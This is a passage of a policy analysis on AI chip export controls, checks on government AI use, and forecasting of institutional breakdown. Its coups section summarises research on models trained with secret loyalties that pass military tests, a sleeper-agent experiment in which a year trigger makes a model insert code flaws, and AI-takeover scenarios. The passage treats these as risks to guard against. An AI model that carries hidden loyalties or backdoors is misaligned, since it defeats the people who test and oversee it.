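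Prices provide some evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' access to computing power. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200 chips, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that the controls allow. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that after the November rule on rented computing power, Tencent's president said that it "sets everyone back in China". The server prices are better evidence than such statements, because Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm when they want a rule changed but no reason to overpay for servers.

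The high price isn't purely an effect of American policy, though, because Beijing has been keeping chips out as well.

### What happened to the chips that China was allowed to buy

Since January 2026 Washington has reviewed H200 sales to China case by case. It approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee licensing data cited in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. But in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

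Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA. Washington had approved ten buyers. If each had received that many, about 100,000 chips would have arrived, or one for every nine approved. Small additional quantities came through intermediaries.

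CNA also reports, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The server prices above imply that an H200 cost roughly $37,500 a year earlier, so $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded the other chips in different quarters or not yet counted them as sold, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported.

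On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without saying why. By then Beijing had limited the supply of H200s more than Washington had. China never got a large legal supply of American chips, so the relaxation of January 2026 provides little evidence of what it could do with one.

### Smuggling, rented chips and the November crackdown

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that officials also worried Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips without smuggling, through subsidiaries abroad.

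According to The Indian Express, a study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns don't show where the chips were. Some developers may have rented them in Malaysia or Singapore, and American rules did not clearly forbid such rentals at the time.

Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, shows how much equipment this route could involve. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List, citing the risk that they would divert chips. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation but has not been charged, and it denies wrongdoing. Alibaba owns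 one of the other six and calls that company's listing "erroneous".

The listing may not change much. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, claimed that it would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of AI chips, because Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips and Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware disagrees in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. This reading seems better, and it would mean the omission matters only for weaker chips and other equipment. Malaysia has advised its data centers against serving the seven companies, which could matter more since it also affects chips already running.

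Enforcement was slow. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the listing. According to unnamed officials quoted in *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted it. A Commerce spokesperson denied part of this account and did not immediately comment on the rest. Estimates of what a restriction will achieve should allow for delays like this one.

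### What could be done with eight months?

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a rival is four months behind, and that a restriction would add eight months if it worked perfectly. The lead would then be 12 months. If smuggling, rented chips and distillation halve the restriction's effect, the lead is eight months:

Lead = existing gap + (1 − leakage) × added delay = 4 + (1 − 0.5) × 8 = 8 months

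Four of the eight months of lead existed before the restriction, so the restriction added at most four. If it also pushed the rival to develop better chips of its own, and those chips saved the rival two months, the restriction added only two. Policymakers have to weigh its drawbacks against those two or four months rather than the total lead of eight.

A lead of a few months could improve computer security a lot. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In four months, the maintainers of widely used software could fix many of its flaws before a hostile government has a similar model, provided they get access to the model themselves. Four months would be too short to replace old control equipment in a power grid or to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

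A delay of a few months would help people living under a repressive government much less. Their police would get the better model a little later, and nothing suggests they would be less repressive by then. This is awkward for the argument, because the evidence of misuse by China is strongest for repression at home, while a short delay is most useful against hacking and other coercion abroad.

Anthropic argues that leads will compound once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Ding, in ChinAI, expects AI to spread slowly, as he found earlier general-purpose technologies did. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a lead of a few months matters little, while a Chinese chip industry built in response to the controls would have time to mature. He notes that even a three-person OpenAI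 team that had AI write all of its code spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the results.

Ding's history is persuasive about economies and armies, which have to reorganize before they can use a new technology well. It is less persuasive about hacking, because an intelligence agency that already breaks into foreign networks doesn't need to reorganize much to use a model that finds security flaws faster.

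### Restricting by country, owner, nationality or use

A restriction can be based on location, the company behind the buyer, a person's citizenship or what the recipient does, and each basis leads to different mistakes.

| Restriction by | Whom it wrongly blocks | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Country | A hospital or an AI safety researcher in China | A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia |
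| Ownership or headquarters | A harmless Chinese-owned business in Europe | A Singapore company that passes chips on to Chinese buyers |
| Nationality | A foreign engineer at an American developer, or an exiled dissident | A smuggler with an American passport |
| End use | A security tester whose legitimate work looks like an attack | A customer who lies, or whose government later takes the chips |

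Nationality is the worst of these criteria. Business Standard calls the June order against Anthropic completely unimplementable, partly because it covered the company's own foreign staff. Citizenship is also a poor guide to whom a person works for, since an exile from Xinjiang and the officer who monitors her family may hold the same passport.

End-use control blocks the fewest innocent people, but it only works if someone can see how the technology is used. A provider of hosted access can see this, though hackers who pose as security testers may still get through, as they did with Claude. When chips are in a foreign data center, the seller knows little beyond what the buyer reports. Even a buyer that keeps its promises can weaken the control. If an online shop in Shanghai buys American chips for its product recommendations, it no longer needs the Chinese chips it was using, and the police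 can buy those instead.

The premise that no narrower remedy would work is therefore fairly strong for chips and weights but much weaker for hosted access, where the main difficulty is distillation. A ban on China has not stopped distillation, since the copying Anthropic describes came through fraudulent accounts. Providers have to look for suspicious patterns of requests whether or not they ban the country, which is a form of end-use control. Distillation is also less clearly misuse than Anthropic's term "distillation attacks" implies. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that distillation is a common technique of uncertain legal status and that American companies have used similar methods on one another.

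### What restrictions cost

The most common objection is that restrictions speed up self-sufficiency. Xiao argues that they block China's usual ways of acquiring technology but accelerate its efforts to build its own. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, similarly argues that tighter controls deepen the shortage that drives China's AI effort. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programs years before the controls.

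Cai is more cautious than either Xiao or Sun. She expects costs to rise first, followed by a push for substitutes, with a leap in ability only after a long process, if at all. She told Guancha.cn that the pressure could even entrench the gap if Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's second-rate products.

The H200 episode supports Anthropic on one point, because relaxing the controls did not stop China's drive for self-sufficiency. When Washington permitted sales, Beijing kept most of the chips out and told companies to favor Chinese ones. Yet Beijing may have learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers, and a permission that the next president could withdraw doesn't change that. The controls have probably already done much of this harm in China. But a restriction on a country that is still content to rely on American chips could lead it to start developing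 its own.

Ding also questions whether a large American lead would make anyone safer. He cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which rival teams trade safety for speed. When each team knows only its own ability, adding teams increases the danger at low levels of capability but can reduce it at higher ones. The model can't predict what the United States and China would do, but it shows that having fewer competitors is not automatically safer. Ding adds that tighter chip controls make cooperation on safety harder, particularly if the two countries want to use the chips to verify an agreement. Anthropic believes that a large lead would give Washington more influence in safety talks. Neither Ding nor Anthropic has much evidence for these claims. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not say what they would be, according to The Vanguard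 USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Restricting a country also harms people who have no say in the decision. Chinese citizens lose access to the best tools for medicine and research, and they cannot vote their government out to get it back. Xiao argues that developing countries lose too, because as access tightens they must either join an ecosystem that a few foreign companies control, on those companies' terms, or spend money they don't have on building their own.

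Finally, governments can cite security to justify restrictions that serve commercial interests. Business Standard claims that most past trade restrictions justified on security grounds were really mercantilism. It says it may be too soon to conclude the same about AI, partly because Beijing, which has gained influence by spreading cheap models, was reportedly considering export limits on its own best ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China to lobby for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, while Nvidia spent years lobbying to sell to China.

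A reasonable test of a misuse justification is whether the government would lift the restriction for money. The United States charges a 25 percent tariff on the H200s it allows into China, but the tariff doesn't make the chips safer in the hands of the Chinese police. If officials believe the chips would seriously strengthen repression or hacking, they should refuse the sale at any price. If they don't believe this, they need another justification for restricting the chips.

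## Checking who can stop a government from misusing AI

Foreign suppliers can delay a government, but people inside the country usually have to stop misuse as it happens. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Several commanders refused orders, 190 legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law, and the president gave in before dawn. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the commanders' refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

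Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police officers, analysts and clerks, who can refuse an order, delay carrying it out or call a journalist. Forethought, a research institute that studies how advanced AI could change society, expects AI to weaken this check, because a model can do some of these people's work and may never refuse. Large bureaucracies are also slow, which has incidentally protected citizens. A leader who wants to prosecute 50,000 opponents needs 50,000 case files, which AI could prepare much faster than people can.

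The American military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the raid on Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and for targeting in Iran. Frontier models are evidently being used in the parts of government that outsiders see least, though neither operation was aimed at Americans.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, so it is a forecast rather than a description of current models. Davidson works at Forethought, according to Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), so the paper and the policy list above are not independent sources.

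One of the three risk factors the paper identifies is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. If autonomous weapons and AI administrators replace soldiers and civil servants, the leader can ignore a strike or a mutiny, and can eventually discard loyal supporters too. This is most dangerous in the military, because competition with other armies could push a country to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has built limits into them.

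Another risk is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell his research staff to train the next model to serve him while appearing neutral. That model could help build its successor and pass on the loyalty, and an army could eventually buy a later model that had the same loyalty but passed all the army's tests. There is some evidence that hidden behavior can survive training. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The experiment falls far short of showing that a model could hide a coup plot from military testers.

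The third danger is exclusive access. If a few people have much better AI than everyone else, they can use it to find gaps in the constitution, plan propaganda or hack military robots that others control. They might not need many robots, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, since nobody outside the group would have tools good enough to detect an AI's hidden loyalty.

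Davidson and colleagues want developers to include a ban on helping with coups in their models' rules of conduct. They also want independent teams to check the models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties, and company security to hold even against the company's own executives. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, make sure that no one person commands enough of it to seize power, and avoid putting all frontier development into a single project. Forethought also suggests technical limits, such as weapons that work only in a defined area or need approval from more than one person.

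A leader planning a coup would presumably remove these safeguards first. The paper concedes this but argues that the leader cannot remove some of them, such as terms of service that a developer enforces technically. It also argues that leaders who never see an easy opportunity for a coup may never attempt one. The first argument is weak in countries where the leader can threaten the developer.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other objections. One feared that a cynical government would "prevent" a coup by putting its own allies in charge of AI companies. Someone answered that sharing power is safer because allies often turn on each other. The reply was that both superpowers kept installing unreliable dictators during the Cold War anyway. Another reader worried as much about hackers, who could impersonate a trusted official or alter the training code. A third said that a government can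 remain democratic and still use AI against everyone outside its borders, who have no say in its elections.

The oddest objection was that a human coup might be less bad than AI systems seizing power for themselves. Suppose a coup would destroy 10 percent of the value of humanity's future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is above 10 percent and a coup would rule it out, the coup reduces the expected loss. The reply was that most people oppose the coup, so its leader cannot have people supervise the AI, and the attempt makes an AI takeover easier. If the AI does hand power to the leader, it was probably obedient all along, so the coup prevented little. Both numbers are guesses. The exchange is more useful for choosing safeguards than for ranking the two dangers, since an audit for hidden loyalties helps against both.

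Forethought also favors training government AI to follow the law, not just instructions, though nobody has settled which laws it should follow or how it should recognize a violation. This training would help least in countries where the law itself permits misuse, which is where safeguards are most needed. Russia's biometric law, for example, exempts the police, so the Moscow metro system would have found the same protesters even if it had been trained to follow the law.

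AI could make oversight easier in one respect, because a model writes out much of its reasoning and automatically leaves records that a second AI system can search for suspicious orders. A corrupt police chief, by contrast, can give an order aloud and leave no record. But the written reasoning does not always match what the model is doing, and the records are useful only if somebody keeps them. Forethought points out that government contracts often require the developer to retain no data. The agency might not keep its own copies either, judging by the title of an article by Ramzanali and Mullins in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*, "Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances".

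### A checklist

An assessor should answer the following questions separately for each agency, because a data-protection regulator may be able to shut down a welfare office's software but have no access to the intelligence service.

| Question | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns that the agency uses the system? | A legal duty to notify a body outside the ministry, and notices that the body has received | A voluntary register that omits police and spies |
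| Who may inspect it? | A right to read logs and test the model without the agency's consent, staff able to do so, and past reports | Briefings by the agency |
| Who can order it to stop? | A binding order that applies during an appeal | A recommendation |
| Has anyone ever done so? | A named system that ended against the agency's wishes and stayed off | A system that the agency dropped to save money |
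| Can insiders report misuse safely? | A law that covers intelligence staff and contractors, and a past whistleblower who kept their job | A hotline that the agency runs itself |

The question about past cases deserves the most weight, because a power that nobody has used may fail the first time. A regulator may have no past cases because it is new or because it is afraid of the police, so the assessor also has to find out whether anyone has tried to use its powers.

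### The United States

American courts and Congress have stopped a secret surveillance program before, but only after nine years and a leak. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected the phone records of most Americans with the approval of a secret court. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the program in June 2013 and still lives in Russia, out of reach of American prosecutors. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it that year.

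The legal route for insiders is less reliable than it looks. Intelligence employees may take an urgent complaint to Congress through their inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine past the legal deadline. Congress found out because the inspector general told it that a complaint existed. Trump fired the inspector general the next year. In January 2025 he fired about 17 other inspectors general without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A judge ruled that the firings broke the law but did not reinstate them.

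Congress has the strongest formal powers but has hardly used them on AI. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that bills on frontier AI have repeatedly stalled in committee, and that the administration's policy framework aims to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier development at all. Autonomous weapons are subject only to a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon could withdraw at any time, and no specific rules cover general-purpose models in the military. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes pending bills that would require independent audits of frontier systems and make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents. These bills mostly concern what developers' models do, so if a ministry or army misused a model that was working as intended, the misuse might never be reported.

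This could change in January 2027. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November elections. A new law would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. But a committee majority can demand documents and question officials under oath without the president's signature. Forethought also proposes using the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, to require logs of government AI use, let national security staff take complaints directly to Congress, and give the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine AI in secret programs.

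States have less power over federal agencies, but they can control what their own police and contractors share. In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state announced that, according to an audit, the license-plate camera company Flock Safety had broken state law by giving federal border officers access to Illinois data. Flock cut off the access and paused its federal pilot projects. Newer state laws on frontier AI regulate developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Legislators removed an earlier clause that would have required yearly outside audits. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law lets a state inspect a federal agency's use of a model.

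### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to set up controls that monitor its models' abilities and behavior, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

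The companies agreed on dates at a follow-up meeting on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

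No court can enforce the accord. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* notes that no agency is responsible for checking compliance and no threshold defines a breach. Trump suggested that a committee might oversee the industry, but The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* found it unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, which all sell computing or software to American security agencies, had executives at the event but did not sign.

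Even perfect compliance would do little to stop the government from misusing AI, because the accord monitors companies. An outside auditor might discover that a model had accidentally hacked a hospital, but has no mandate to ask how the Pentagon or the immigration service uses the same model.

The executive branch can stop a developer almost at once, as it did with Anthropic in June. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* complained that weeks later there was still no official notice of what had triggered the order or why it ended. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would likely use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, reads this as a threat that makes the voluntary agreements not fully voluntary. A developer that refused to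 help with unlawful surveillance would face the same threat. Anthropic has taken its dispute with the Pentagon to court, but citizens whom an agency monitors in secret rarely know they have grounds to sue.

### China

Chinese officials face a lot of oversight, but nearly all of it comes from the Communist Party leadership above them. Party committees supervise the courts, the prosecutors and the police, and party inspectors do arrest powerful officials. Sun Lijun, a former deputy minister of public security, received a suspended death sentence in 2022 for bribery and other crimes. A police chief who used AI for his own purposes would risk arrest, but nobody has the power to stop a use that the leadership wants.

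Under rules from 2023, developers must register generative models with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass an assessment that includes tests for forbidden political content before offering them to the public. The rules do not cover models that an organization uses only internally, so a police force can run its own without registering it. The system helps the state monitor companies but gives citizens no information about how the state itself uses AI.

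Chinese courts can restrain a company's use of AI. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the facial data of a law professor who had objected to its new facial recognition gates. Citizens may also sue government agencies, but a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court bars suits over what the police and state security agencies do under their criminal procedure powers, which is where AI surveillance matters most. In 2017 the court's president publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western idea.

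Much of what outsiders know about the Xinjiang platform comes from leaked documents and researchers who reverse-engineered a police app. A Uyghur woman in the Netherlands who helped publish some of the documents in 2019 said she received death threats. On the checklist, then, superiors in China control their officials effectively, but almost nothing constrains the superiors themselves.

### Britain and the European Union

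Britain's AI Security Institute is good evidence that the government has technical skill, but it examines developers' models, not the government's use of them. It has no legal power to demand a model or block a release.

In Britain, a minister and a judge must both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, a commissioner inspects the agencies that use them, and a special tribunal hears complaints. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had stored people's data unlawfully for years. It also ruled that the Home Office had failed to follow up warnings while it went on approving warrants, but it did not cancel the warrants.

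The ordinary courts have ruled on AI more directly. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The ruling was a successful but modest check, because the force wrote a new policy and later resumed using the technology. Insiders are less able to act as a check, because British law gives members of the intelligence services who leak secrets no public-interest defense, however serious the wrongdoing they reveal.

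Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents about a model, test the model or have independent experts test it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are only a few months old, so there is little record of their use.

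The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, including by private contractors. The European Commission could therefore take a model off the European market without learning that a member state's intelligence agency was running a modified copy. The Act does cover ordinary police work. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. Those uses need approval from a judge or an independent authority, within 24 hours if the case is urgent. If an intelligence agency shares a system with the police for ordinary policing, that system loses the exemption because its use is no longer exclusively for national security.

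Courts in EU countries have ended government systems. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch program that combined government databases to pick out possible welfare fraudsters. The court ruled that SyRI was too opaque to check and violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain. A ministry had wanted to keep the system, but the government did not appeal.

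### When the checks exist and fail

Secrecy can end a lawsuit before the court hears any evidence. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a foreign surveillance program because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists with contacts abroad, could not prove that the government was monitoring them. De Mooy contrasts the US government's unpublished framework for frontier models with its export rules, under which the encryption strength or chip speed that triggers a review has long been public and only the testing methods have been secret. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees control over American AI policy moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, the part of government where inspectors and judges have had the most trouble getting answers.

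Exemptions also weaken oversight, though more openly. Many transparency rules, including those in the EU's AI Act, exempt national security, and US agencies' public inventories of their AI systems omit national security systems too. An assessor who finds a long and detailed inventory should therefore check which agencies had to contribute to it.

An inspector with full access can still fail for lack of skill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, should have been central to the decisions of June 2026. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period and could not even talk to other agencies. Its new director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job within days. The article is by a former White House staffer who supports government action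 on the risks and notes that his views are not OpenAI's. Forethought suggests that Congress revive its own technology office, which it closed in 1995.

The NSA's phone program shows how a lack of skill can lead to disobedience. The secret court had allowed searches only for numbers reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In 2009 the agency admitted that an automatic alert list had been checking nearly 18,000 numbers against incoming records, and only about 2,000 of them met that standard. This automated process had broken the court's orders every day since 2006, though no analyst had decided to ignore them. An internal review found that no single person had fully understood how the system worked, and the judges had relied on the agency's own description of it. The judge then required approval for each search for about six months.

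Sometimes the government doesn't comply. In 2021, India's Supreme Court appointed a technical committee to find out whether the state had used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, against journalists and politicians. The committee found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined but could not establish that it was Pegasus. The chief justice announced that the government had not cooperated, but it faced no further penalty.

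A government can also change the law after a ruling goes against it. In January 2022 the EU's data-protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to a crime. By the end of June, a new regulation allowing Europol to keep much of that data had come into force. The supervisor challenged the change in court but lost because the court held that he had no standing. Europol had not broken the order by then, because the order no longer applied to the data. An assessor who records that a regulator stopped a system should check a year later whether it is running again.

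## Estimating whether institutions will last as long as the capability

Chips and model weights can outlast the government that received them. That government may lose an election or fall in a coup, and its successor then inherits the capability. It may also dismantle its own courts while still in power. An assessor therefore has to estimate how likely a country's institutions are to last as long as the capability is useful.

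### The breakdown calculation

Suppose a country has the same chance, p, of a serious institutional breakdown every year. Its chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n years in a row is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The rest is the chance of at least one breakdown:

Chance of at least one breakdown = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 3 percent a year, this comes to 14 percent over five years and about 26 percent over ten. The right value for n is usually how long the recipient could keep using the capability after the supplier wants it back, not the length of the contract.

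The formula assumes that p is constant and that each year is independent of the others, and neither is true. The risk rises around disputed elections, wars and the deaths of rulers. A country might have a risk of 1 percent in each of eight ordinary years and 10 percent in each of the two years around a succession. Its risk over the decade is 25 percent, almost the same as with a constant 3 percent a year. But its risk over two years is 2 percent if both are ordinary and 19 percent if they are the succession years. A constant p is therefore a tolerable simplification for a long grant, but it can be badly wrong for a short one.

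Breakdowns in different countries are also linked. If a supplier has ten partners, each with an independent 2 percent risk of breakdown per year, it has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one in a given year and less than a 2 percent chance of losing two or more. But V-Dem counted 12 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2005 and 44 in 2025, which suggests that some of the causes are shared. A supplier should therefore expect to lose several partners in the same year more often than it would if the risks were independent.

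The capability itself may also raise p. If Davidson and colleagues are right about AI-enabled coups, a government that receives very strong AI becomes easier to take over from inside, so an estimate of p based on the last century would be too low.

### Where a value for p can come from

The best-known attempt to forecast breakdowns comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than half a million people. Most were civil wars or "adverse regime changes", meaning a sudden loss of democracy, a state collapse or a radical revolution. The 141 episodes amount to 1.9 percent of about 7,500 country-years, a reasonable first guess at p for a country the assessor knows nothing else about.

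To find out what set the unstable countries apart, the researchers took 117 of these episodes and looked at each country as it was two years before the trouble began. They compared it with three stable countries from the same region in the same year. They tried many variables and kept four:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality
- armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries
- state discrimination against a minority

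The resulting model correctly classified about 80 percent of the countries that were about to become unstable and about 82 percent of those that stayed stable. For adverse regime changes alone, it got nearly 88 percent of each group right.

Regime type was the strongest predictor. Partial democracies whose politics had split into hostile, winner-take-all camps had odds of instability more than 30 times those of full autocracies. The odds for full democracies and full autocracies did not differ significantly, so the model gives no reason to expect a dictatorship to fall sooner than a democracy.

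Even with 80 percent accuracy, the model would be wrong about most of the countries it flags in a given year, because breakdowns are rare. In 1,000 typical country-years there would be about 19 breakdowns. The model would flag about 15 of them, along with roughly 180 of the 981 country-years without one. Only about 8 percent of the flagged countries would then break down, compared with about 0.5 percent of the others. These figures are rough, because the researchers measured accuracy on matched cases rather than on the whole world, but an assessor can use them as two values for p. Over ten years, 8 percent a year becomes 57 percent, and 0.5 percent becomes 5 percent.

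The ten-year figure for flagged countries is probably a little high. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that entered the top tenth of estimated risk became unstable within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten. The risk was therefore somewhat lower in the second five years, presumably because the most fragile countries had already become unstable.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the model is partly circular. Its rating for hostile camps takes low-level political violence into account, so the model in effect uses violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of unrest, which hardly changed the results. Slides from Parus Analytics put the best amateur forecasters, known as superforecasters, at about the same accuracy as the model.

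The more serious limit for AI decisions is that the model is built around sudden events. A loss of democracy normally counts only if a country drops at least six points on a 21-point scale within three years. Hungary lost 28 of Freedom House's 100 points over 20 years, according to Freedom House's *After 20 years global decline these basic freedoms have been hit hardest*, and a decline that slow might never count as a loss of democracy. Suppliers should worry about recipients like this, whose governments weaken the courts a little each year.

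V-Dem's data can fill this gap. It counted 45 liberal democracies in 2009 and 31 in 2025, a net loss of about 2.3 percent a year. Countries left the group at a higher rate than that, because the net figure is offset by countries that joined. V-Dem also lists a country as "autocratizing" once its Electoral Democracy Index has fallen by at least 0.1 during an episode of decline. In 2025, it added ten of the 134 countries that had not been on that list a year earlier.

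| What counts as a breakdown | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war, adverse regime change or mass killing, 1955–2003 | 1.9% | 17% |
| Loss of liberal democracy, net, 2009–2025 | 2.3% | 21% |
| A marked decline in electoral democracy, 2025 | 7.5% | 54% |

The last row is probably too high as a long-run average, since recent years have set records for the number of countries in decline. About 70 percent of the episodes of decline in the current global wave were later reversed. A recovery helps a supplier that suspended hosted access, since it can restore it. It helps much less if the supplier transferred weights, because the government in power during the decline had the model the whole time.

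An assessor has to choose the definition before choosing the number. The broadest definition suits a tool for monitoring people, because a government can abuse it long before a coup. If the main fear is that a rebel army will seize a data center, the definition in the first row fits better.

### Ten years of ratings for six countries

The average country is a poor guide to any particular one, so the next step is to look at how a country's ratings have changed. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016) describes conditions in 2015, and the 2025 edition describes 2024. Freedom House doesn't revise old scores, and it introduces changes of method gradually, so the editions are roughly comparable. V-Dem recalculates all its past scores every year, so comparing a new score with one printed in an old report is misleading.

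| Country | Freedom House, 2016 edition | Freedom House, 2025 edition | Significant fall in V-Dem's liberal democracy score, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 95 | 92 | No |
| France | 91 | 89 | No |
| United States | 90 | 84 | Yes |
| India | 77 | 63 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 18 | No |
| China | 16 | 9 | No |

V-Dem counts a fall in a country's score only if it is at least 0.05 and larger than the uncertainty in the scores. China has little room to fall on that index, but Freedom House's figures show that conditions there still got worse.

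Britain is harder to assess. V-Dem put it on the list of autocratizing countries in 2025, although its liberal democracy score shows no significant fall over ten years. The list uses a different index and measures change from the start of each country's decline rather than from 2015. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call such starting points arbitrary in many respects. An assessor could reasonably leave Britain's p unchanged for now and treat the listing as a reason to review it next year.

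India's 14-point fall shows that an assessment of India from 2015 would have been out of date well before 2025. For a ten-year grant, that matters more than whether India's current score is above or below some line. The trend doesn't give the probability that India will lose another 14 points.

### The United States in 2026

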